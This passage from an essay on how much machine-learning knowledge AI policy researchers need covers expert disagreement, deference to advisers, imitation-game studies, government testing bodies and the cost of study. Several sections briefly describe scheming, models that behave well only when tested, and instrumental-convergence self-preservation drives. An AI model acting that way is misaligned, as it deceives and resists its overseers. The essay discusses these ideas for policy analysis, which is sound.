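METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the newer results. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results are second-hand, but they are a reason not to leave judging safety research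 to a chatbot yet.

Sometimes no amount of technical fluency helps a reader judge research, because the evidence is secret. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so even an outside machine learning professor can't check it.

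### Do specialists agree about what is useful?

Specialists can find faults in an experiment that most policy people would miss. They still disagree about which experiments are worth doing.

*Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. They were most excited about mechanistic interpretability (working out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers), black-box evaluations and governance research. They did not agree on the field's mistakes. Some thought it had relied too much on theory, some that it had supported the leading AI companies and so encouraged a race, and others that it had neglected policy. The sample was not representative and included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which many interviewees criticised, so the real range of opinion was probably wider.

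Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided", according to Transformer. He attributes the surge to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Google DeepMind has also pulled back from some of its own interpretability work. Supporters hope that interpretability could expose a model that behaves well only when it knows somebody is testing it, while sceptics doubt that anyone will explain enough of a large model to rely on the result. Both sides include people who could rerun each other's experiments, so a lack of technical skill doesn't explain the disagreement.

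There is a similar dispute about "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. Transformer quotes critics who compare this research with attempts 50 years ago to teach apes language. They say that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers, and that researchers worried about AI may be too ready to see rogue behaviour. The critics take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it.

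Peer review doesn't resolve such disagreements. Two experiments at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, show how much reviewers differ even on ordinary scientific merit. In 2014 the organisers, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, gave the same 166 papers to two committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them (26%). Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, and the committees disagreed on 23% of them.

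Those figures look fairly low partly because both committees rejected most papers, so they would often have agreed by chance. If each had accepted 23% of the papers at random, they would have disagreed on only 35% of them. The papers a committee accepted are a better guide to its reliability, and in both years the other committee rejected about half of them.

The reviewers also had an easier task, because they were judging whether a paper was good research, not whether it would make AI safer. Many safety researchers avoid peer review anyway, and Transformer reports that they often publish on forums because even a fast conference takes about three months. A policy researcher therefore can't assume that peer-reviewed safety research is useful or that unreviewed research isn't.

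### Machine learning skill is not knowledge of safety arguments

Someone can be good at machine learning without knowing why some people think advanced AI is dangerous. One of the main arguments is instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as self-preservation. For example, a system designed to maximise a company's profits and one designed to cure diseases would both have a reason to stop people switching them off, because neither could pursue its goal while it was off.

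*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate-level training or at least a year of professional experience in machine learning. Most invitees had published at NeurIPS. Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of the term.

Field's abstract misreports this result, stating that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. That is a much more striking claim, and anybody who read only the abstract would repeat it. A policy researcher could find the mistake by comparing the abstract with the results, without knowing any machine learning.

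Respondents were also less familiar with other safety ideas than with the basics of machine learning. The table shows the share who had never heard of each concept or had only heard of it.

| Concept | Share unfamiliar with it |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2% |
| The AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Empirical risk minimisation | 43% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |

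People can know an idea without knowing its name, though. Empirical risk minimisation means fitting a model to minimise its average error on the training data. Nearly all of these people must have done this, yet 43% had at most heard of the term. Similarly, 51% agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, so many who did not know the phrase "instrumental convergence" seem to have accepted part of the argument.

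Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the safety literature. People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field had participants read an article, usually a warning about technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This is some evidence against his explanation, although the reading took less than five minutes.

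The survey also had a response rate of only about 10%, and people interested in safety may have been more likely to respond. It included at most about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field also took part in, so their lower reported familiarity with machine learning is weak evidence about safety researchers in general. The other respondents' low familiarity with safety terms is more credible, because a bias toward people interested in safety would probably have raised it.

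This affects what a policy researcher should study. An ordinary machine learning course will teach logistic regression but may never mention alignment arguments such as instrumental convergence. The programme Levin recommended was better in this respect because it could include an alignment curriculum. Knowing the alignment arguments helps a reader notice when a result addresses the wrong risk, and knowing machine learning helps them notice stale tests and odd scoring rules. Someone who knows only the arguments might accept a weak experiment because it supports those arguments, which is what critics of scheming research worry about.

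### How often does policy work call for this judgement?

As of 2022, Locke_USA had never needed to make this judgement in more than three years of policy work outside safety research. The UK did not yet have an institute for testing models, and the EU had not passed its AI Act. In 2026, more officials have to read safety research for their jobs.

Some policy work involves assessing developers' own tests. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, so officials in Brussels have to decide whether an evaluation was good enough. If they received a report like METR's on Sol, they would have to decide whether benchmark scores from OpenAI and a long-term trend are adequate evidence when the main test has failed. Reading fluency would help them a great deal, because most of the relevant facts are in that one document.

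Officials may also have to assess a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer might argue that its model cannot help terrorists make a biological weapon, and that its filters would stop them even if the model could help. The first claim might depend on a low score from a test that gave the model only one attempt at each question. The second might depend on filters that nobody outside the company has tried to bypass. Finding both problems would show that the argument is incomplete, but not that the model is dangerous.

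Funding decisions are harder. The UK AI Security Institute gives grants for alignment research, so someone has to choose between proposals whose approaches specialists dispute. Applicants also have a reason to describe ordinary capability research as safety work, which Ren and colleagues list as a cause of safetywashing. They suggest concentrating on problems that will remain or get worse as developers train larger models. This would help an official reject some proposals, but not decide whether interpretability deserves more money than scalable oversight. A few months of study probably wouldn't settle that either. Officials can instead fund several rival approaches and pay independent teams to repeat the most important experiments.

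Locke_USA had already made an exception for people whose policy work concerns safety research, and all three decisions fall under it, so these examples contradict Locke_USA less than they seem to. The group of people it covers has clearly grown since 2022, but a staffer who works on chip exports or deepfakes may still go years without having to judge an alignment paper.

Rare decisions can be important. A mistaken judgement about whether a dangerous model is safe to release could matter more than years of well-informed briefings. That is a strong reason to involve someone capable in each such decision, but the rest of the office doesn't need to take the same course.

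## Can trusted advisers stand in for one's own knowledge?

Advisers can answer most of the technical questions that come up in policy work. But choosing them is difficult, because people outside a field often can't tell whether an expert is good or just confident.

Locke_USA's plan to ask three to five trusted people is a form of deference, adopting an expert's judgement instead of forming one's own. Policy people already do this with lawyers and economists. Levin objects that they still have to assess their advisers' judgement on the technical question itself. There are ways to do so without knowing the answer oneself, and some require no knowledge of machine learning.

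### How much does a second opinion add?

Suppose an official asks several advisers whether a developer's filter would stop a determined attacker, and each adviser has a 75% chance of being right. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority of three advisers has an 84% chance of being right, which is the chance that all three are right (0.75³, or 42%) plus the chance that exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also 42%). With five advisers, the chance rises to 90%, so Locke_USA's figure of three to five seems sensible.

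If all the advisers rely on one source, their majority answer is right 75% of the time, however many the official asks. If they all repeat the same source half the time and work out their own answers the other half, a majority of five is right 82% of the time, slightly less often than a majority of three independent advisers.

The same arithmetic shows why Levin's objection matters. Suppose half the people who look like experts to an outsider are right 75% of the time, and the other half are guessing. A majority of five picked at random is right 72% of the time, so the official would do better to rely on one good adviser. Adding advisers can even reduce accuracy. If each expert has only a 40% chance of getting a question right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

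Advisers on AI safety are probably far from independent of one another. The field is small, and many of its members have worked for the same few companies and non-profits, read the same forums and taken money from the same funders. People also tend to trust those they already know, so an official's advisers may well have met through one another.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when a second expert's agreement adds anything. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers two experts, X and Y, who both believe a claim. The strength of their combined evidence is:

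(chance X believes it if true ÷ chance X believes it if false) × (chance Y agrees with X if true ÷ chance Y agrees with X if false)

For an expert who is right 75% of the time, the first ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3. If Y is equally accurate and fully independent, the second ratio is also 3, and the two multiply to 9. An official who started out undecided should then be 90% confident. If Y always follows X, the second ratio is 1, and the official should stay at 75%.

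Y may also add nothing despite sometimes disagreeing. If Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not X is right, the ratio is still 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1. But Y can be useful without separate data. If Y reads X's paper, looks for flaws, and agrees 80% of the time when X is right and 40% when X is wrong, the ratio is 2, and the official can be 86% confident that X is right when Y agrees.

An official should therefore ask how each adviser reached their opinion. A second adviser is worth hearing if they read the methods section and tried to get around the filter, even if they work down the corridor from the first, but not if they have only heard that the paper is good.

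### Judging experts from outside

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a layperson choose between experts who disagree. All five are available to some extent for AI, but they are least available for the questions about catastrophic risk that Levin cared about most.

| Evidence | How available is it for AI? |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Often public, but laypeople can't check many of the technical claims |
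| Agreement among other experts | There are surveys, but the experts may share sources |
| Credentials and other experts' opinions of them | Plentiful for machine learning, scarce for AI safety |
| Interests and biases | Employers are easy to find, shareholdings and funding less so |
| Track records | Good for short-term predictions, poor for catastrophic risk |

A layperson can learn something from a debate between experts without being able to check their premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more. For example, a reader who knew nothing about AI or government could see that Locke_USA took Levin's claims one at a time and that Levin then edited his post. Goldman warns against judging experts by how quickly and smoothly they reply, because coaching can also produce quick, smooth replies. That warning seems relevant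 to legislative hearings, where some witnesses have had a lot of practice.

Credentials are a limited guide to choosing an adviser. A machine learning professor has mastered a difficult subject, but many of the researchers in Field's survey didn't know the main arguments about AI risk. An official who wants advice on those arguments needs some other sign that the professor has studied them.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of all. He argues that laypeople can use them, even though judging whether an expert was right in the past seems to require the same expertise, because some claims become easy to check later. Only specialists can now say whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there that day will know. Similarly, anyone can check a prediction about an AI model's test score once the score is out. But a claim that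 some method will keep a far more capable system under control may be impossible to check until it is too late to choose another method.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that Goldman's approach won't reliably give laypeople a better justified opinion when experts conflict. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, goes further and argues that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices' and suffer from much the same biases. Mizrahi's claim is more plausible for forecasts, but it is too pessimistic about many of the questions officials ask. An engineer who says that fine-tuning is cheap, for example, is reporting a well-established fact.

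### Do AI experts forecast better than generalists?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters" to predict AI progress, among many other subjects. Superforecasters are people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting competitions, mostly on world affairs. By the summer of 2025 some of the outcomes were known, and the Institute scored both groups' forecasts in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual results.

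| What the forecasters predicted | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition maths problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, so knowing the subject seems to have helped. But these aren't really separate tests, because anyone who expected rapid progress in general would have done well on every one. Across all the questions with known answers, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

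Both groups also expected slower progress than actually occurred. Adding advisers doesn't help when they share a mistake like this. An official who consulted twenty of these experts instead of five would have received much the same wrong answer, and might have felt surer of it.

The Institute found no clear link between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was. The track records therefore give an official a reason to prefer some people's predictions about next year's models, but hardly any reason to prefer their views on extinction.

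### Learning to talk to specialists

The sociologist Harry Collins spent decades among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space from events such as colliding stars. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment, but he learned to discuss the physics and even argue about it. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, call this interactional expertise, an understanding of specialists' work gained by spending enough time in conversation with them, without doing the work. They believe this understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. It is roughly what Levin wanted policy people to have.

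Collins tested himself with "imitation games", in which judges try to tell a pretender from a real expert. He reports two of them in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). In the first, a physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to another gravitational-wave physicist. Nine other physicists in the field read the anonymous answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which set was his, and two mistook his answers for the physicist's.

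In 2015 he took a harder test with eight new questions, which other people also answered. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Average mark from 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Average mark from 2 social scientists new to the subject |
|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| 3 astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
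| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The astronomers and astrophysicists worked in the same department as the gravitational-wave physicists, and one had reviewed papers and sat on committees in that field. They still scored much closer to the social scientists than to Collins. If AI is similar, a general machine learning course may not help much in judging a dispute about scheming or interpretability.

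The right-hand column shows that the social scientists who were new to the subject gave everybody roughly the same mark, which is what Levin was worried about. Collins concludes that the public is "very easy to fool". That is a lot to infer from two markers, but it fits the argument that laypeople struggle to pick experts by listening to them.

Collins did much better as a marker. He gave the gravitational-wave physicists 23 and the astronomers and astrophysicists 13, so he could recognise specialists in a subject he had never practised. An official needs this ability to choose advisers. The test was small, though, and Collins designed it himself. It also measured whether answers sounded like a specialist's, which is easier to judge than whether a specialist is wrong.

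Other imitation games fit the theory. In Scientific American's *Scientists Know Better Than You*, Collins says that judges couldn't distinguish colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by questioning them. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier test in which blind people were better at imitating sighted people than the reverse, presumably because they had spent their lives listening to sighted people talk. The analysis of that test treated repeated results from the same participants as independent, which can make evidence look stronger than it is. Arsal and colleagues ran a new version about crossing the street, used a statistical method that accounted for the repetition, and also found evidence that people can learn by listening to others. But results from people who have spent a lifetime among sighted people are weak evidence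 of what an official could learn in a few months.

### Is that the same as reading fluency?

Interactional expertise doesn't fit neatly into the four levels of technical fluency. Collins had it without being able to do the physics, so it requires no hands-on skill, but it goes beyond reading fluency. Collins and Evans's earlier book *Rethinking Expertise* ranks it above knowledge gained from reading research papers, because papers leave out much of what specialists tell each other.

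A paper from 1996 shows what a reader can miss. Joseph Weber, a pioneer of the field, claimed to have found a correlation between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. The paper looked respectable, and to an outsider it might have seemed worthy of a Nobel Prize. When Collins asked physicists about it, he discovered that he was the only one who had read it. Weber had already lost so much credibility that nobody thought it worth their time. A policy researcher with excellent reading fluency and no contacts could easily have briefed a minister on it. (Ignoring people because of their reputation has its own risk, which is that they are occasionally right.)

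This knowledge also goes out of date. By 2015 Collins had been attending only about one meeting a year. He thought the physicists were all wrong about why they might build a detector underground, but they had changed their minds over the previous decade and he hadn't noticed. He says a short conversation could fill most technical gaps of this kind. But learning whose opinion to take seriously takes years, and he had lost that ability for much of the field.

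This somewhat weakens both sides of the 2022 argument. Levin's programme of a few months' reading would not teach someone which alignment researchers their colleagues trust, so it doesn't fully solve the problem he raised. The few hours a week he suggests for keeping up might help more if the person spent some of them talking to researchers. Locke_USA's method works best for people who already have such contacts, and a newcomer to policy may have none. Jamie B's suggestion of befriending a few engineers looks better than it first did, although friends from one company would share many of the same opinions.

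Collins and Evans themselves object to people using "interactional expertise" to justify joining technical debates without showing that they have it. An official who has only talked briefly and informally with some researchers should probably not claim it either.

### Technical staff inside government

Governments can also employ people to find and question experts. One competent team can do this for hundreds of officials who will never have time to build their own contacts.

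The US Congress had such a team in the Office of Technology Assessment, created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its staff convened a panel of outside experts and interested groups for each major study, and its reports usually set out options instead of recommending one. A member who couldn't judge the science could at least see that both parties had helped choose the questions. But the reports were often slow, and some Republicans thought them biased. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when a new Republican majority wanted to cut spending. A science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, now does part of its work.

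Britain has probably gone furthest with this approach for AI. The UK AI Security Institute has no direct regulatory powers, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that it works closely with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, so its findings can reach the prime minister quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents about their models that list vulnerabilities the institute found. Transformer noted that these documents listed none found by its American counterpart.

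That counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). A shortage of expertise doesn't seem to be its main problem, since Transformer describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington. The center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026).

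But nobody in the government or at the leading AI companies is legally required to listen to it. When the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested the technology only days earlier. Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that the test results apparently had little influence. More technical knowledge among the people making the decision might have changed that, but more at the centre would not have.

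The centre has also become less useful to outsiders. In June 2026, the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of AI models. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), the centre has no permanent head, and two anonymous former officials say that its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that politicians could alter or suppress its findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money. State legislators and congressional staffers can no longer read its new assessments, so they have to find other advisers.

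The centre's budget is $10 million a year. The British institute gets almost six times as much according to Transformer, and about eight times as much according to the Associated Press. A House bill would double the centre's funding, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress it is hard to recruit people who can test models because they could easily earn more in industry.

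Unlike the other two, the EU's AI Office has legal power over developers. The AI Act lets it demand documents and test general-purpose models, either itself or through independent experts it appoints. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine the developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A scientific panel can formally warn the Office about a dangerous model, and the Act requires the panel's members to be independent of AI companies.

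However, the Office is part of the Commission, so it is less independent than the separate agency some politicians wanted. In *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) notes that the European Parliament called in 2017 and 2019 for a European AI agency to supply technical, legal and ethical expertise, and warns that institutions are hard to change once they exist. The Office has had its enforcement powers for only a few months, so there is little evidence yet of how well its technical staff and lawyers work together.

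### When the experts work for the companies

Many of the people who know most about the leading AI models work for the companies that build them. Officials can't simply avoid these people, because nobody else has seen the unreleased models or knows how the companies trained them.

Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of the research paid for by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of the research paid for by drug companies. The companies could have produced this gap without lying, by funding research only on their most promising drugs or by withholding disappointing results. But if 95% of a company's studies come out well, an official learns very little from one more good result.

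For the same reason, an AI company's engineer is most useful on facts that others can check, such as how many attempts a test allowed. Their opinion on whether the model is safe to release deserves less weight, unless it goes against their employer's interest. For example, an engineer who says the company's filter is easy to get past is probably worth believing.

Independent testers may have conflicts of interest too. METR had to get OpenAI's approval before publishing its post on Sol, and CAISI tests models that developers provide under voluntary agreements. Edwards reports that developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards, which makes the tests more informative. A tester who embarrassed a company might worry about getting the next model late or not at all. The AI Office can fine a company that refuses access, so its staff have less reason to worry about offending developers.

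Governments could hire experts away from AI companies, but these experts may stay loyal to their former employers, or others may suspect that they do. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a respected former Anthropic researcher, lost his job as head of CAISI after four days. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. If the government rules people out because of where they used to work, it loses many of the candidates who understand the models best.

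Contractors can also have a stake in the industry they help agencies judge. In October 2026, the company Scale published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help government agencies judge the chemical risks of AI models. Scale published it through a partnership with CAISSI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Scale also sells services to AI developers, and Meta bought 49% of it in 2025. These ties don't make the test bad, but an agency that plans to rely on it should have a chemist with no stake in the industry review the questions.

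Competition between AI companies gives officials some independent advice. Google's engineers have good reason to look for flaws in OpenAI's safety claims, and they know where to look. Their advice is less useful on whether the government should regulate the whole industry. All the companies have money at stake in that decision, so officials may learn little more from hearing the same answer from five of them than from one.

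## What does self-study of machine learning cost?

Learning enough machine learning to answer a technical question oneself takes from a week to two years, depending on the level of fluency required, while an adviser can often answer it in an afternoon. Many of the courses are free, so learners mainly give up time they could spend on other work or study.

### How long each level takes

Someone aiming at policy can start with BlueDot's *Frontier AI Governance*, which requires no technical qualification. BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety* introduces the main kinds of safety research. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time programme in London where people who can already code learn to build and test models. Participants at LASR Labs, also in London, write research papers under supervision.

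In an appendix to Levin's post, Aaron Scher estimated that learning the basics of alignment takes 20 to 150 hours, though he called his opinion "highly non-expert". Leonie, a German law student, paused her degree to study programming, statistics and machine learning for about a month each. She described this in *How to get technological knowledge on AI/ML (for non-tech people)*.

The levels in the table are judgements based on what each programme teaches.

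| Programme | Time | Level | What people can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot's governance course | 40 hours, over six days or six weeks | Conceptual literacy | Discuss the main ways to govern advanced AI |
| BlueDot's technical course | 30 hours, over six days or six weeks | Conceptual literacy, some reading fluency | Explain what each kind of safety research is for |
| Scher's alignment basics | 20 to 150 hours | Conceptual literacy to reading fluency | Start summarising alignment papers |
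| Leonie's programme | About three months, almost full-time | Reading fluency, a little hands-on skill | Follow the technical parts of governance papers; write simple programs |
| ARENA | Five weeks, full-time | Hands-on skill | Build a small language model; design and run an evaluation |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks, full-time | Research skill | Write a paper with a supervisor |
| Master's degree in machine learning | One or two years | Hands-on skill, sometimes research skill | Train models and complete a supervised project |

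ARENA takes five weeks and Leonie took three months, but she started with no programming, while ARENA looks for applicants who already code well in Python and know some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA reports that 571 people applied for its May–June 2026 run and 26 completed it, 12 of whom had or were working on a doctorate. A politics graduate would need something like Leonie's first two months, and probably more, before applying.

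ARENA's participants estimated that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks on average. They estimated 1.3 weeks for the evaluations module, which is the most relevant to policy and took one week in the course. These are guesses by people who had just enjoyed the course, but they suggest that somebody who can already program could learn to write a basic evaluation fairly quickly. One participant said the programme's main benefit was the structure and motivation to learn the material at all, rather than speed. Many people who plan three months of self-study will presumably not finish it.

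On average, participants rated their competence in evaluations at 3.7 out of 10 before the programme and 7.3 afterwards, but ARENA did not report a test of their skills, so it is hard to say how much they improved. Six had full-time safety jobs arranged by the end, all from offers they received before the programme began.

Becoming a research engineer takes much longer. *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering* suggests 700 to 1,400 hours, or 16 to 32 months at 10 hours a week. Its author was not yet a research engineer and based the estimate mostly on other guides. The guide divides the work into levels of 100 to 200 hours. Leonie apparently wrote in a comment under her post that she reached the third level. That would be 300 to 600 hours, which fits three months of nearly full-time study.

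Leonie found that she understood governance papers better because she knew what terms such as "supervised learning" and "overfitting" meant. Learning statistics also made her other research more solid. Even so, she guessed that two introductory readings and governance papers themselves could give people most of the knowledge they need for governance. She thought the rest of her programme added some value but did not know how much. If she is right, the first few days of study are far more useful than the third month.

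Degrees contain even more material that a policy researcher may not need. Leonie considered a semester of computer science, but decided against it because the early courses were mostly basic mathematics and hardware. *How to be an AI Safety Research Engineer* also criticizes lectures on things that don't matter, though it says a master's is a better use of time than a doctorate.

### What the same months could teach about policy

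A person who spends three months on machine learning could have spent them learning how a legislature works, how governments set budgets, and what existing statutes allow. Suppose they persuade Congress to authorise $50 million a year for a new agency that tests AI models. The agency may still get nothing, because Congress normally provides the money in separate appropriations bills. Someone who has worked through one budget cycle would know to talk to the appropriations committees as well.

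People can learn much of the general knowledge of procedure and law from books and part-time courses. GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* covers federal and state proposals in about five hours a week from September to December, with live sessions after working hours. A student could take it alongside a technical course, so studying machine learning doesn't necessarily mean giving up that knowledge.

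Writing briefly for officials is harder to learn alone. Anybody can practise cutting a 30-page paper to one page, but they won't know whether they kept the right material until an official has to make a decision with it. An internship or a patient former official can provide that feedback.

Some knowledge comes only from doing the job, and the people MATS interviewed thought so too. This includes who really makes the decisions in an office, which objections are serious, and when it is too late to change a draft. Contacts also come from doing the job, since officials tend to trust people who have already done useful work for them. A first policy job is therefore probably the worst thing to give up for self-study, because it provides both this knowledge and contacts, and may not still be available three months later.

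### What does a year's delay cost?

In a comment on Levin's post, Benjamin Todd estimated how much lifetime impact someone loses by starting a career a year late. He and Levin were discussing whether to spend a year building up the AI safety community before going into policy, but the same calculation applies to a year of study. Levin had assumed that AI would arrive in 20 years and had apparently estimated the loss at 10–20%, which Todd thought was too high.

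Todd assumed a 5% chance each year that advanced AI would arrive and make all further work worthless, and that a person's productivity grows by 30% a year until it reaches 100 times its starting level, which takes about 18 years. On these assumptions, a year's delay reduces the person's expected lifetime impact by 6.6%. A year of study is therefore worthwhile only if it raises their later productivity by at least about 7%, because 1 ÷ (1 − 0.066) = 1.07.

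The loss is close to the yearly chance of AI arriving, and it is easy to see why if the career has no fixed end. Let s be the chance that work still matters a year later, here 0.95, and let p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on be the person's output in each year of their career. Their expected lifetime impact is:

V = p₀ + s × p₁ + s² × p₂ + …

If they start a year late, every term moves back by one year and gains another factor of s:

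s × p₀ + s² × p₁ + s³ × p₂ + … = s × V

They therefore lose 5% of their impact. The 30% growth rate and the cap don't change this figure, because the delay reduces impact by the same proportion in every year of the career.

Todd's figure is higher because it accounts for retirement. Someone who starts a year late but retires on the same date also loses their last year, when they are most productive. For a career of about 42 years, this adds about 1.6 percentage points, bringing the loss to Todd's 6.6%. If productivity could grow only tenfold instead of a hundredfold, the loss would be 5.9%, so the result doesn't depend much on that assumption.

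Levin objected that the chance of AI arriving was probably lower over the next decade and higher after that. Todd tried 2% a year for ten years and 7% afterwards, and the loss rose to about 8%, because most of the person's impact comes late in their career, when the 7% rate applies.

### From a year to three months

Three months is a quarter of a year, so the loss with no fixed retirement date is 1 − 0.95^(1/4), or about 1.3%. If the yearly chance is 20%, the loss is 1 − 0.8^(1/4), or about 5.4%. To make up for the loss, study would have to raise later productivity by about 1.3% in the first case and 5.7% in the second. The table applies the same formula to other programmes.

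| Time away from policy work | 5% yearly chance | 11% yearly chance | 20% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (a six-day course) | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Five weeks | 0.5% | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Three months | 1.3% | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| One-year master's | 5% | 11% | 20% |
| Two-year master's | 10% | 21% | 36% |

If AI has a constant 5% chance of arriving each year, it is as likely as not to arrive within about 14 years, or by around 2040. At 20% each year, that falls to about three years.

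Forecasts made in 2026 imply a wide range of rates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its expert panel gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, before 2100, with a median date of 2050 if it does arrive by then. Together these figures imply about 2% a year. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date in July for the first general AI system was October 2032, which implies about 11% a year. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark saw a roughly 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system whose successor is built without human involvement, which implies about 30% a year.

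The 5% rate therefore falls between the expert panel and Metaculus, and 20% falls between Metaculus and Clark. Experts in the Institute's earlier tournament expected slower progress than occurred, which is a reason to use a rate above 2%. But policy work could still be valuable after any of these events. Governments might have more to decide after AGI arrives, in which case the right rate for Todd's model would be lower than the forecasts imply.

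### Where the model could mislead

The most important assumption is that study delays the person's whole career, including every later promotion. If three months of study count as experience, or a student studies during a summer when nobody would have hired them, later promotions aren't delayed. With Todd's numbers, losing only the first year's output would reduce lifetime impact by about 0.13%, around a fiftieth of his estimate. Whether study delays a person's progress can therefore matter more than whether the yearly chance is 5% or 20%.

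Leonie's case falls between the two extremes. She studied almost full-time while working part-time as a research assistant at the Legal Priorities Project. She was probably gaining some contacts and experience as well, so the model would overstate her loss.

It could also understate the cost. Policy opportunities arrive unevenly, and a staffer who joins an office just after it finishes its AI bill may wait years for another. In Todd's model, early years are unimportant because a beginner produces so little, but a beginner in the right office might have unusual influence. Conversely, if an important decision is two years away, someone could study now and lose very little.

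### Should people study before they start, or when they need to?

Locke_USA thought policy people should wait to study machine learning until technical knowledge had proved useful in their own work. If a hundred newcomers each study for three months, that takes 25 years of working time in total. Locke_USA guessed that only a quarter of them would need it, and if only those people study, the total falls to about six years. People who wait also know which topics they need, such as evaluations, chips or watermarks, and can skip the rest.

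Levin suggested doing the technical part first, because it might be easier to try a full-time technical job and then switch to policy than to go the other way. Locke_USA agreed that a technical job at a mainstream organisation could sometimes help, but thought this didn't happen often enough to change the advice for most people. They were disagreeing about jobs, which appear on a CV, so their exchange is little help to someone planning to study alone.

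A better objection to waiting is that someone who puts off learning machine learning could easily never do it. Locke_USA's reading backlog was already more than three times what they had time for, and a person that busy may discover that they need to understand evaluations but have no time to learn. Three months of full-time study might be 450 hours, which would take nearly a year at 10 hours a week.

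People also have to know a little before they can tell that they need to know more. The policymaker who didn't know fine-tuning was cheap had no obvious reason to look it up. This is a good reason to take a short course before starting, especially since the loss from a week is small even at the 20% rate, but it is a much weaker reason to study for three months.

### How quickly does technical knowledge go out of date?

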